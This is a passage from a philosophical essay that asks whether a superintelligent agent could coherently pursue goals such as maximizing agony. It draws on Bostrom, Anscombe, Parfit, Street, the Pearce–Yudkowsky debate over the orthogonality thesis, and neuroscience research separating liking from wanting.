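The example of worlds A, B and C assumed that we can count minutes of experience. But Mogensen points out in *Welfare and felt duration* that a minute sometimes feels much longer or shorter than it is, and that small animals with fast metabolisms, or future digital persons, might experience time very differently than we do. If a computer ran a human mind at a thousand times its normal speed, ten minutes by the clock might contain about a week of experience. An agony agent that counted felt minutes would want to run its victims' minds as fast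 as possible, whereas one that counted clock minutes could save electricity by slowing them down.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question which kind of duration affects the value of an experience. Another is whether, if consciousness comes in degrees, two equally intense pains could matter differently because one is more conscious. As with the comparison between mild and intense bliss, different agents can have goals that build in different answers, and they can pursue those goals before philosophers settle what is valuable.

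Copies raise the further problem of how to count experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom and in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that are exactly alike, while on the view he calls Unification, there is a single experience with two brains underlying it. He leaves aside whether there would be one person or two.

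Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, there would be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain, because the copy would not add any pain. It would also be less wrong to torture somebody if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed in a distant galaxy, an implication he finds far-fetched. The universe may well be infinite, in which case random processes will have produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure, since every experience already exists.

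His other main argument concerns evidence. Physicists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 kelvin even if 2.7 is correct, but they will be rare, which gives us a reason to trust our reading. If each exact experience could occur only once, observers with bad readings would no longer be rare in the relevant sense, and we would lose that reason.

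Unification is also odd. Bostrom observes that if it were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state no other brain had been in, and stop at 10:34.

Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines surgeons swapping two identical brains across an operating table, one small piece at a time. There is no moment at which you cross to the other side, yet you end up there, so Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there are two exactly similar streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter which brain we say has moved.

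Bostrom's moral argument uses a conviction about torture to infer how many experiences there are. It ought to persuade people who share that conviction, but the agony agent does not. The agent could still accept the argument about evidence, because it needs to trust its own measurements as much as anyone does.

The answer would greatly affect what the agent did. If Duplication is true, running the same ten-minute program of agony twice produces twenty minutes of agony, so the agent could easily add more by copying software. If Unification is true, the second run adds nothing, so the agent would have to make each victim's agony slightly different.

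Even Duplication does not help if the universe already contains infinitely many minutes of both agony and bliss. Ten more minutes would not increase an infinite total, and applying the utility function above would require subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer. The agent would need a different rule, perhaps one that counted only the experiences it could affect. The bliss agent would have the same problem.

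Some cases also fall between one experience and two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious mind. Engineers slide a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pull the halves apart, leaving two computers that run the same program. He argues that the experience doubles when the insulation goes in, because each half then works independently. Before that, current could have flowed around an obstacle in one half through the other, even if it never did.

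But imperfect insulation may let a signal through only some of the time. Bostrom concludes that in some such cases the number of identical experiences is not a whole number. An agent with a utility function can handle this, because it can assign a utility to one and a half agonies as easily as to two.

How many experiences exist is a separate question from how much to care about the number. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life* accepts that two identical copies of a person would have two experiences, but denies that there is an objective answer to whether one should prefer this. Just as some stamp collectors want only one of each stamp, a bliss agent could want each kind of bliss to exist only once. It would be no less consistent than an agent that wants as many copies as possible.

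### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what he wants it for, he replies that he just wants it, not for anything. Someone who took him seriously would try to find out what he thought was desirable about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or is delightful in some way, or he wants something to call his own. Anscombe thinks that if he rejects every suggestion, we no longer understand what he means by saying he wants it.

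We might suspect the man of joking, but not Quinn's radio man, who really does go around turning on radios. Unlike Smithies and Weiss, Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, is inclined to say that the radio man wants to turn on radios and that this gives him at least some reason to do so, if not an especially good one.

An old doctrine called the guise of the good lies behind both examples. Tenenbaum's *Guise of the Good* (2013) explains it as the view that an agent in some way thinks of everything it desires or pursues as good. A more radical version adds that every judgement that something is good motivates whoever makes it. The agony agent might satisfy the ordinary version by seeing something good in agony. The radical version would create a further difficulty if the agent also judged relief from agony to be good, because it would then be drawn towards relief as well.

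In a survey of the debate, also called *The Guise of the Good*, Orsi explains that "good" here stands for various more specific qualities, such as being beneficial, agreeable, beautiful or morally right. The agent need not think what it wants is good overall, and it may be mistaken in seeing it as good. For example, a man who picks up the wrong bottle and puts an irritating solution in his tired eyes still sees something good in what he is doing.

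One reason to accept the doctrine is that explaining what people do usually involves showing how it made sense to them. A neurologist could explain how the man's arm moved without mentioning that he thought eye drops were a good idea, but most people would feel the explanation left out why he used them.

Donald Davidson gave a more technical reason, which Velleman (1992) discusses in *The Guise of the Good*. Suppose a cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage will do so. If we write down what she wants and what she believes, we get "I improve the taste" and "sage will improve the taste", but these don't imply anything about what to do. Davidson thought the natural way to express her desire was "it is desirable to improve the taste". Together with her belief about sage, this supports adding some.

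### Stocker and Velleman

Kirwin (2023) writes in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that critics of the guise of the good accept that it gives an attractive and straightforward picture of human action, but object that human action isn't always straightforward. Michael Stocker and David Velleman are two of the best-known critics.

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Stocker argues that people don't always want what they think is good, and can want things they don't think are good. Someone worn down by illness or despair may still believe something is good but no longer want it. People who are furious, jealous or humiliated often want somebody to get hurt, and not always the person who upset them.

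A defender can reply that an angry man does see something good in hurting people, such as relief or getting even. This is often true, but it is less convincing if he has calmed down and says honestly that he saw nothing good in it and wanted it anyway. Orsi's survey describes another response, from Joseph Raz, who thinks that actions done out of emotion, such as smashing the dishes in a rage, are less than fully intentional. But this response wouldn't cover the agony agent, which may spend years on its plans.

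Velleman's objection is more general. He points out that small children want things long before they have any idea of what is worth wanting. Adults seem to teach them that idea by correcting desires they already have.

Velleman then considers a subtler version of the doctrine, according to which desiring something is a special way of regarding it as good, rather than a belief that it is good, much as believing something involves regarding it as true. He replies that fantasy also involves regarding something as true. A man who daydreams that he has won the lottery represents it as having happened, without judging whether he has won. Belief differs from fantasy because it aims at truth, so people normally give up a belief when the evidence is against it.

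If desire were a judgement of value, it would have to aim to be correct about what is worth bringing about. Velleman looks for such an aim by comparing desires with wishes. A woman can wish she had been born in Venice, but she can't desire it, because it is too late. He concludes that desire aims at the attainable, and finds no comparable evidence that it aims at the good. On his view, from the agent's own perspective, a desire no more justifies an action than a fantasy justifies a belief.

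His account of the difference between desires and wishes is plausible, but his argument from it is not conclusive, because desire could aim at both the attainable and the good. Orsi's survey reports that Tenenbaum compares "I want to use eye drops but there is nothing good about using them" with "I believe it is raining but it is false that it is raining" and finds both paradoxical. If so, desire would be related to goodness much as belief is to truth, even in children who could not put this into words.

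The comparison is imperfect, because hardly anyone says the sentence about rain, whereas smokers often say that they want a cigarette and that there is nothing good about it. Some defenders reply that the cigarette still appears good to the smoker, just as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer to someone who has measured them both. They may be right, but if a thing can appear good to someone who firmly believes it is bad in every way, "appearing good" becomes hard to distinguish from simply being attracted to it. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* attributes a related complaint to Williams, who thought that going from wanting a thing to thinking of it as good takes an extra step.

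### What the agents could say for themselves

Milton's Satan is the usual test case because he appears to want evil for its own sake. Anscombe thought that even he sees something good in evil, namely the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman objects that this makes Satan rather sappy, since he would still love the good.

Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good from an alternative, the guise of reasons, which holds that we desire to act only in ways we believe we have reason to act. On this view, Satan needs only to believe that an action's being evil is a reason to do it, and he seems to believe this. Raz instead denies that Satan acts for reasons and explains his behaviour by the allure of being contrary, which we can at least understand.

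The agony agent is in some ways harder to understand than Satan. Satan wants evil because it is evil, so he has opinions about good and evil, though inverted ones. The agony agent may have no such opinions. If we asked why it wanted agony, it might say, as an angry person would, that somebody deserves it. But then it would really want punishment, and the agony of an innocent stranger would not satisfy it. If it said that agony teaches people courage, it would really want courage. Every answer that makes the agent easier to understand seems to change its final goal into a different one.

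The agent could simply say that agony is good. Orsi's survey notes that defenders of the guise of the good generally let the agent's own conception determine what it sees as good, "with no special restrictions". In that case the doctrine allows an agent to want agony, provided the agent believes or has some impression that agony is good, which most people would find appalling.

Those who want to exclude it must therefore explain what an agent cannot see as good, and why, which is difficult. The survey asks why seeing his enemy's destruction as good should explain a man's actions if seeing the mere satisfaction of his desires as good should not. If wanting one enemy to suffer is intelligible, it is not obvious when the want stops being intelligible as the number of people grows and the grudge fades.

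The red agent seems better off, because it could say that red is a lovely colour to see, which is the kind of answer that Anscombe thought ends the questions. People also want things to exist that they will never encounter. Many who live far from the sea want there to be blue whales, and would be sorry to hear that the last one had died, even though it made no difference to their lives. The red agent could want experiences of red to exist in much the same way.

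However, a person who wants whales to exist can usually say something about them, for instance that they are magnificent or that they have been here for a long time. If the red agent can say nothing about red except that it wants experiences of red to exist, it is in the same position as the man with the saucer of mud. Great intelligence would not help the agent, because it has not overlooked anything that further thought could supply.

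Between these extremes, Chalmers describes possible agents he calls "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion, but who judge that certain things are important, such as the advancement of science, and work towards them. He holds that they have desires and that their judgements give them reasons. They differ from the radio man, who makes no such judgement about radios. In support, Chalmers cites neuroscience research suggesting that "wanting" and "liking" can each occur without the other. A Vulcan could therefore want experiences of red to exist because it judged them important, even though seeing red would give it no pleasure. On this account, a Vulcan that judged agony important would be equally intelligible.

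Even if Anscombe is right and the agony agent does not strictly want anything, it would still have a goal in Bostrom's less demanding sense. Her argument would affect how we should describe such an agent, but it would not make the agent any less possible.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Even an intelligible want may be irrational. Parfit thought this was true of a hedonist he describes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit rules out the obvious explanations. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt more than one on Wednesday, and he accepts that he will be the one suffering. He also knows that Tuesday is only a part of the calendar, and he doesn't believe that anything about the day makes pain less bad.

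On any one day, the man's preferences can satisfy all four axioms. On Monday, they fit a utility function that gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays. But his preferences change once it is Tuesday, when he cares about his present pain in the normal way. Suppose he has a fairly painless operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay a pound to move it to Tuesday, even though it would be agonising then. On Tuesday morning he would pay another pound to move it back. He would then have the same Wednesday operation as before and two pounds less.

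Sharon Street defends him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post written in reply, Street distinguishes two readings of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. He may then seem irrational because of this conflict rather than his attitude to Tuesdays.

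Alternatively, his indifference might last all through Tuesday. He would then have no reason to regret his decision, and nobody could take his money by moving the operation back and forth. A sensation he doesn't mind might not be agony, depending on whether pain by its nature motivates. But he might instead hate every second of it and still stand by his choice, as a marathon runner can hate the last mile without regretting that she entered. This man would be consistent from one week to the next but would still seem very odd.

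Street thinks that such people are odd but not mistaken. She calls them ideally coherent eccentrics, and includes Gibbard's Caligula among them. On her view, a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, so someone whose values really were coherent and left out Tuesdays would have no reason to care about them. She suggests that we find this hard to accept because we tend to picture an ordinary person with one peculiar habit. A consistently indifferent person would be so unlike us that we should think of him more as a visitor from another planet.

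Parfit uses a different case in *On What Matters* (2011) to argue against views of this kind, which he calls subjectivist. His argument can be set out as follows.

1. According to subjectivists, people have a reason to do something only if it would serve what they want, or what they would want after learning the relevant facts and deliberating carefully.
2. We can imagine a man who, even after all this, has no desire to avoid a future period of agony, and no other desire that the agony would frustrate.
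3. Subjectivists must therefore say that he has no reason to avoid it.
4. But he does have a reason to avoid it, because of what agony is like.
5. So subjectivism is false.

Street would reject step 4 as a claim about the imaginary man. She can accept that every actual person has a reason to avoid agony, because every actual person has values that agony would frustrate. Many readers will find step 4 more certain than any theory of reasons, but others will feel less sure of it once they try to imagine someone who, after full reflection, has no objection to agony.

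Whoever is right, the argument threatens the possibility of the agony agent less than it may appear to. Step 2 requires that we can coherently imagine a well-informed man with no desire to avoid agony. If Parfit denied this, he would lose the example he needs against subjectivism. Parfit and Street agree that such a man is conceivable but disagree about whether the man is making a mistake.

The agony agent also avoids the charge of arbitrariness that Parfit brings against his hedonist, who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays. An agent that wants as much agony as possible can treat every day and every victim alike. Someone who thinks this agent is irrational has to appeal to the nature of agony, as Parfit does in step 4, and also argue that one creature's agony gives other creatures a reason to prevent it.

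### Whether a neutral experience is worth having

The red agent would have a good answer to Anscombe if experiences were valuable in themselves, whether or not they were pleasant. Thomas Nagel thought they were. In a passage that Lee quotes, he sets aside everything that makes a life's experiences better or worse and claims that what remains is still "emphatically positive".

Kriegel argues for a similar conclusion with a hypothetical choice. You can have a medical procedure tonight that permanently removes all your experience but leaves your behaviour unchanged, or you can live a life with noticeably more pain and frustration than pleasure. He expects most people to choose the unpleasant life if the pain isn't overwhelming, and takes this to suggest that we value being conscious as such. He acknowledges that such arguments are controversial.

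The choice is hard to interpret, because someone who refuses the procedure might be thinking of her children, or of the books she could still read, or might just be afraid of something so much like death. To exclude such influences, Lee compares two nearly empty worlds. One contains a creature that only ever experiences slight brightness. The other contains a similar creature in a permanent dreamless sleep. Lee can't see why the world with the brightness should be better, although he allows that somebody might prefer it.

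Lee also argues that if consciousness had a lot of value in itself, being awake during a root canal could sometimes be better than being unconscious, which few people believe. One could reply that its value is tiny, so even the faintest pain outweighs it. But a mere preference could easily be mistaken for a value that small.

He also suggests that the view partly reflects where we happen to live. Philosophers in Hell, who experienced only pain, fear and failure, might conclude that consciousness is bad in itself. If we think they would be generalising from an unrepresentative sample, we should ask whether Nagel, in more fortunate circumstances, did the same.

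Chalmers is more sympathetic to neutral experiences, although his subject is which beings matter morally, not which experiences are good. He discusses a blob on the ocean floor whose only mental life is an occasional experience of brightness. Declan Smithies thinks the blob plainly doesn't matter for its own sake, since nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to think it does matter, perhaps because any experience brings some acquaintance with the world, but he is much less sure about the blob than about his Vulcans, who can think and act.

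If Nagel is right, there is something good about every experience of red, and the red agent can say so when Anscombe asks what it wants such experiences for. But the taste of salt or the sound of a low rumble would be just as good in this respect, so the answer explains wanting consciousness of any kind better than it explains insisting on red. It helps the agony agent even less, because the consciousness that Nagel counts in favour of an experience of agony is also present in bliss.

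## Whether understanding suffering would make an agent care about it

An agony agent has to know a lot about agony, or it would be bad at producing it. Some people think this knowledge would stop the agent from wanting agony, because nobody can fully understand what agony is like without being motivated against it. Parfit thought that a man who doesn't mind his own future agony is ignoring a reason he has. The stronger view is that no man who fully understood his future agony could fail to mind it. If that is true, a superintelligence could neither want agony nor ignore the agony it caused while making paperclips.

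The philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, defended this view in the comments on LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ*. The FAQ illustrates rational choice with Jane, who chooses a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane is irrational, because a cow's preference not to have its throat slit is much stronger than her preference for a hamburger over a veggieburger. Other readers answered that rationality means being good at getting what one wants, whatever that is. Pearce soon began discussing paperclip maximizers with Yudkowsky. The exchange probably took place in March 2013, when the FAQ was last revised. Pearce reprinted his side in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014).

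### Pearce's argument

Pearce spread his reasoning over many comments, but it can be set out as follows.

1. A superintelligence understands the world, and experiences are part of the world.
2. To understand an experience fully, one has to grasp what it is like for the creature having it, as well as its causes and effects.
3. Being disturbing is part of what agony is like, so whoever grasps agony fully is disturbed by it.
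4. No creature's experiences matter more than another's just because of whose they are, and a superintelligence would know this.
5. So a superintelligence would be moved against anyone's agony as it would be against its own.

Step 1 depends on Pearce using "superintelligence" to mean a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which understands experiences as well as it understands physics. He accepts that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and humans into paperclips, or even into matter that does nothing but suffer, without any idea of what this was like for them. He thinks a machine so ignorant doesn't deserve to be called superintelligent. So Pearce doesn't really disagree with Bostrom about skill at planning. But his argument implies that the agony agent could exist only as long as it didn't know what it was making.

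For step 2, Pearce uses the example of bats, which navigate by echolocation. A zoologist might know everything about how echolocation works and still not know what it is like. Pearce thinks we would have to add something like a bat's neural machinery to our own brains to find out.

For step 3, the most distinctive part of the argument, Pearce imagines scientists using electrodes and indoctrination to make a man value paperclips above everything. If the man then studied neuroscience, he would learn that paperclips seemed valuable to him only because his brain had linked them to its pleasure centres, and that the right drugs would make the value disappear. Agony, by contrast, doesn't get its badness from anything else, Pearce says. Unlike the man, who can sensibly ask whether paperclips are really worth having, someone in unbearable agony can't sensibly ask whether it is bad for him.

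Sadists seem to be a counterexample, since they know that their victims suffer and enjoy it. Pearce replies that sadists misrepresent this suffering, because the sight of a frightened victim releases opioids in their brains and the resulting pleasure colours their idea of the victim's fear. The fear itself contains no pleasure. He compares the sadist to a patient who finds everything funny while surgeons stimulate part of his brain, and who would laugh even at his own child drowning. When another participant raised the possibility of a "Cow Satan", Pearce answered that as far as he could tell such a being was impossible.

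### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky once believed something similar. He says he gave up that belief in 2003, when he thought he had worked out why happiness seems bound to attract every possible mind.

Yudkowsky first points out that predicting a mind doesn't require sharing its motives. A paperclip maximizer could know exactly how much Pearce wants to be happy, and predict what he would write about happiness and why, without being happy or at all sympathetic. For Yudkowsky, knowing something means being able to rule out ways the world might have been, and the maximizer would have ruled out as many as anyone. If "understanding" is defined to also require sharing the feeling, a machine could keep getting better at prediction without coming to understand happiness in that sense.

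He also offers an explanation of why happiness seems so compelling. The brain keeps a record of its own motivation, and introspection doesn't reveal how the record works, so the motivation looks like a simple property of happiness itself. When Pearce imagines another mind that understands happiness, he imagines it containing the same record, so he imagines it being attracted to happiness too. But a mind could examine the record without obeying it, just as a programmer can read and understand an instruction to erase a disk without running it.

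Finally, Yudkowsky applies the argument in reverse. Suppose a conscious paperclip maximizer found paperclips as compelling as we find happiness. If fully understanding a feeling meant being moved by it, then fully understanding this creature would compel us to make paperclips. Most people would rather say that we could understand the creature without making paperclips. By the same reasoning, the creature could understand our happiness without being moved to promote it.

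All three replies rest on the need for a mechanism by which a fact could motivate every possible mind. Learning the fact would at some stage have to take control of what the mind does, however it was built. Yudkowsky thinks that once we knew how this worked in a human brain, we could design a mind without the part responsible.

Yudkowsky's explanation of the pull of happiness is a hypothesis, and he gives no experimental evidence for it. But it can weaken Pearce's case without being proved, because Pearce's main evidence that happiness and agony would move any mind is how they seem from the inside, and they would seem the same if Yudkowsky were right.

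### Pearce's answers

Pearce replied that he and his critics meant different things by "understand". He agreed that a psychopath knows his victims suffer and can often predict people better than they can predict themselves. But he said the psychopath doesn't represent his victims' suffering as vividly as if it were his own. Pearce thought this was ignorance, and that a psychopath who came to represent suffering that vividly could no longer harm people wantonly, since it would be like harming himself.

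He found the conscious paperclip maximizer a harder case. He coined the word "clippiness" for what it would supposedly feel about paperclips, and doubted that such a feeling could exist unless it was a kind of pleasure. If it could, he accepted that humans were partly ignorant too, and that the remedy was to add clippiness to our brains. But he couldn't say how a mind that felt both clippiness and bliss would choose between them, and admitted that he was floundering. His best guess was that nature contains only one scale of felt value, from agony to bliss.

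This guess would answer the objection if true, but Pearce has little evidence for it beyond the animals we know, which all share one evolutionary history. The objection also works without clippiness. A heroin addict's craving is an experience, and a doctor who has never had it may treat addicts very well. If fully understanding a craving requires having it, and therefore being moved by it, a mind that fully understood everybody would crave heroin, as well as revenge on behalf of everyone with a grudge. Pearce might say that it would weigh these cravings against stronger ones, as he wanted Jane to do with the cow's preference. That is sensible, but it means that a mind can fully understand a craving and still decide against it.

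Pearce also argued against the idea that the felt pull of happiness is just a record of motivation. He had heard that heroin produces bliss without desire, and he said neuroscientists can produce either one without the other by interfering with different chemicals in the brain. Yudkowsky replied that the desire comes later, when the drug has worn off and the user remembers the bliss. He suspected that a mind permanently incapable of desire could not be happy.

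This evidence is also awkward for Pearce. If someone can feel perfect bliss and want nothing, knowing bliss first-hand is not enough to make anyone pursue it. Pearce could reply that agony is different, or that the blissful person recognises the value of bliss without being moved by it. But if an agent recognised that agony is bad without being moved by it, the agent could continue to produce agony.

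### Pain that people do not mind

Another participant in the discussion distinguished two questions that Pearce and Yudkowsky had treated as one. The first is whether how an experience feels can be separated from its effect on motivation. The second is whether one mind can know everything about another without having its experiences.

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis describes a madman who feels pain but has no wish to be rid of it. The example is meant to show that someone can have the feeling of pain without the motivation to end it. The madman's pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach, and it turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. Lewis counts this as pain because the madman is in the same state that, in other people, results from injury and makes them want the pain to stop. On this view, pain must motivate most members of a population,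 but there can be exceptions.

Some philosophers deny that a state with such odd effects could feel like pain, and the story can't settle the matter, because Lewis stipulates that the state feels like pain. Pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, is a real condition that looks similar. People with it say that they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda described six of them in *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988). The patients could recognise a painful stimulus, but they didn't pull away from it in the normal way or show the usual distress, and some smiled. In every case the damage included the insula, a fold of the brain's surface that helps connect sensation with emotion.

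One interpretation is that pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that these patients have lost the unpleasant part. If so, they do not contradict Pearce, because they feel pain but are not in agony. In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), the philosopher Colin Klein argues instead that they have ordinary pains but no longer care about their bodies, which would also explain why some of them ignore threats. If Klein is right, pain motivates people only because they already care about what the pain concerns, and an agent that never cared about it might have the pain without being motivated by it. The patients' behaviour fits both interpretations.

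The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have studied the same separation in pleasure, mostly in rats. They measure "liking" by running a liquid into a rat's mouth and filming its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter things, much as human babies do. They measure "wanting" by how eagerly the rat seeks or works for food.

Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar reached their tongues. They seemed to like sugar as much as before, although they had stopped wanting it.

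Wyvell and Berridge (2000) taught rats to press a lever for sugar, and separately taught them that a signal meant sugar was coming. They then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a small brain region. When the signal appeared, these rats pressed the lever much more than untreated rats did, although pressing no longer produced any sugar. When they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more pleasure than those of untreated rats.

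In a later experiment, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that make the body crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, so they now wanted something they had only ever disliked.

These experiments make it hard to believe that a feeling and the motive that goes with it are always the same thing, at least for pleasure. But the rats' faces are only indirect evidence of what they felt, which is partly why Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks. "Wanting" here means a pull towards a reward or a signal of it, which is much simpler than a plan to fill the universe with bliss.

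Nobody has found a comparable case for agony, in which a person is plainly in agony, with all its unpleasantness, but has no wish for it to end. This gives Pearce's view some support, although the lack of cases may partly reflect how we use the word, since we would hesitate to call something agony if the person did not want it to stop.

### Knowing a mind from outside

Yudkowsky thinks a maximizer that could predict everything about happiness would have nothing left to understand. Many philosophers would disagree because of an example from Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Lewis thought she only gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red, but others think she learns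 a fact. If they are right, a maximizer that has never felt anything is ignorant of many facts about what experiences are like.

Yudkowsky hasn't shown that they are wrong, but he may not need to, because Mary's discovery need not change what she wants. She could learn what red is like, find it quite pleasant, and go back to her research without making red one of her goals. Pearce would answer that agony, unlike red, isn't neutral. He would then have to show that the missing knowledge would change an agent's goals, not just that the agent lacks it.

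Another argument leads to the same conclusion. *Repairing Yudkowsky's anti-zombie argument*, a LessWrong post, argues that a mind with perfect knowledge of a human brain would have to run the brain's computations down to the quarks, because any approximation would make its predictions imperfect. If those computations produce experiences in the brain, they would also produce them in the larger mind. A superintelligence that knew everything about a man in agony would therefore contain his agony, whether it wanted to or not.

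A participant in the FAQ discussion put a similar argument to Yudkowsky, who replied that a model can give the right answers without copying the process it models. He used the example of Goodstein sequences, which follow a rule that can make a number grow very large before it shrinks to zero. For the sequence that starts at four, the number of steps needed to reach zero has over 120 million digits. But mathematicians have proved that every such sequence ends at zero, so a program that immediately prints "0" is always right about the ending. Perhaps a superintelligence could use a similar shortcut to predict a suffering brain.

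An agent probably couldn't predict everything without simulating it in full, and predicting an outcome this way does not reveal the steps that lead to it. But an agent rarely needs to know all of this. One that wants agony to exist only has to know which actions lead to more of it, just as a doctor can tell that a broken leg will hurt without simulating every particle in the patient's body.

Yudkowsky also accepted that a maximizer's models of people might well be conscious, since it would have no reason to avoid making them so. The maximizer would then contain suffering, but the suffering would not necessarily affect what it did, just as patients' pain does not by itself change a hospital's budget. The participant who pressed the argument had already pointed out that a human's pain also occurs in only part of the brain, yet we still say the human is in pain. However, that part has strong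 connections to the parts that make decisions. An engineer could leave such connections out of a machine, or the machine could remove them.

Pearce's conclusion follows only if a full-spectrum superintelligence feels other creatures' agony in the part of itself that makes plans. Containing that agony elsewhere in its mind would not be enough. He is right that a mind consumed by unbearable agony would probably stop making paperclips, but it might also stop doing everything else, so a clever agent would have a good reason to avoid learning about agony by feeling it. If the agony agent's models of its victims suffered, it would get some of what it wanted just by planning.

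### Other creatures' agony

Even an agent that felt agony in the relevant part of itself might only want to end its own agony. Someone who can't bear the sound of a baby crying may comfort the baby, but he may also just block out the sound with earplugs. The egoist could agree with Pearce about how bad agony is and still not care whether anyone else was in agony. Step 4 is supposed to get from wanting to end one's own agony to wanting to end that of others.

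Pearce defends the step by comparing other people with one's future self. In his example, Jill is thinking of spending her pension savings. She can't feel old Jill's preference not to be poor, but she would be foolish to ignore it for that reason. Pearce thinks she would be just as foolish to ignore a slave's preference to be free because she can't feel that either. He thinks her sense of being the centre of the universe is an illusion of perspective, which natural selection favoured because it helped her ancestors reproduce.

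The comparison works only if Jill would be irrational to ignore her future self regardless of what she cared about, and Street would deny that. It also confuses what Jill believes with what she wants. A mother knows that her son is objectively no more important than the boy next door, but she still buys shoes for her son. She is under an illusion only if caring more about someone is the same as believing that he is objectively more important.

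To support the idea that shared feeling would prevent cruelty, Pearce cites people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He says such people couldn't run death camps. However, Baron-Cohen and colleagues reported in 2016 that people with the condition did not score higher than others on a measure of empathy. Feeling a copy of another person's sensation may be quite different from caring about them.

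Jonatas Müller (not the Müller of Müller and Cannon) tries to do without the comparison in *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*. He starts from the claim that even if we live in a simulation and are wrong about nearly everything else, we can't be wrong that our good feelings feel good and our bad feelings feel bad. He concludes that these feelings are the only things whose value anyone can verify directly, and that other supposed values, such as equality, are either means to good feelings or errors. He then argues that personal identity is an illusion, so a superintelligence would have no basis for favouring its own feelings and would have to care about the feelings of all creatures.

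A commenter whom Jonatas Müller calls Carl objected that people also directly experience approval when they picture an equal society, and anger when they see unfairness. Müller answered that such reactions depend on beliefs about the outside world, which might be false, whereas a good feeling concerns only itself. This is a real difference, but it concerns how certain we can be of something, not how much it matters. For example, a woman may be more certain that her tea tastes nice than that her brother is alive, and still care more about her brother.

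Carl also pointed out that programmers already write software whose preferences are about a model of its surroundings and never involve pleasure or pain. Müller conceded that a machine without feelings would have to infer that feelings exist, and that it might end up believing in no moral values. He had also said that by "value" he meant ethical value, which does not necessarily influence behaviour. Given that, his argument supports at most a claim about what a superintelligence should do, not a prediction of what it would do.

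His point about identity also proves less than he hopes. If there are no selves, the egoist's goal may be confused, because it is about the egoist's "own" experiences. But the agony agent wants there to be agony, no matter whose, so it could agree with everything he says about personal identity without giving up its goal.

### Valence as a fact about the world

In his replies, Yudkowsky assumes that a complete scientific account of agony could leave out its badness. Valence realists hold instead that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is as real as its physical structure and comes with value. The blog post *Thoughts on the 'Is-Ought Problem' from a Qualia Realist Point of View* defends this position as an answer to Hume, who doubted that statements about what is the case could imply what anyone ought to do.

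The post's central idea is that explaining an experience in physical terms doesn't show that it lacks value. If scientists discovered that bliss is a certain mathematical pattern of activity in the brain, people would tend to conclude that bliss is "only" a pattern, so nothing about it can be valuable. One could equally conclude that some patterns are blissful, and that physicists have been describing valuable things all along without describing their value.

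The post also suggests that philosophers underestimate valence because they think about it while feeling more or less all right. Someone who touches a hot stove knows which way to move to escape the pain. But to a person with a cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known, every direction seems equally bad. A sufferer quoted in the post called it "a major ethical emergency". The post compares experienced meditators who say that pain is an illusion to people who have taken morphine. Morphine changes the pain, but nobody thinks it gives the patient a deeper insight into what the pain was like before.

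This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that explaining agony in physical terms would make it unimportant. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, who agrees that happiness is important and denies only that every mind would care about it. A pattern in a person's brain can be agony for that person without affecting what a machine wants.

The author comes close to admitting this. He or she writes that beings without the physical equipment to have an experience cannot access its quality, and concludes only that facts might lead to obligations among beings who share such experiences. An artificial agent might not be one of them. The author also concedes that he or she has no decisive argument, and is puzzled by how one moment of experience can refer to another.

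As a possible way forward, the post imagines a superintelligence that could have any experience, compare them all, and rank them from worst to best. But an agent could rank experiences accurately without preferring the ones at the top, just as a wine judge can rank twenty bottles well and still prefer beer. The agony agent could use the ranking to find the worst experiences and create those.

### Moral truths and moral motives

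Other moral realists expect a superintelligence to oppose suffering even if it never feels any. They reason that a mind far more intelligent than ours would learn all kinds of abstract truths. It would understand calculus and know that no bachelor is married, so it would be surprising if it failed to notice that agony is bad. A fully rational mind that knew this would act on it, just as it would give up smoking if it knew that smoking was a bad idea.

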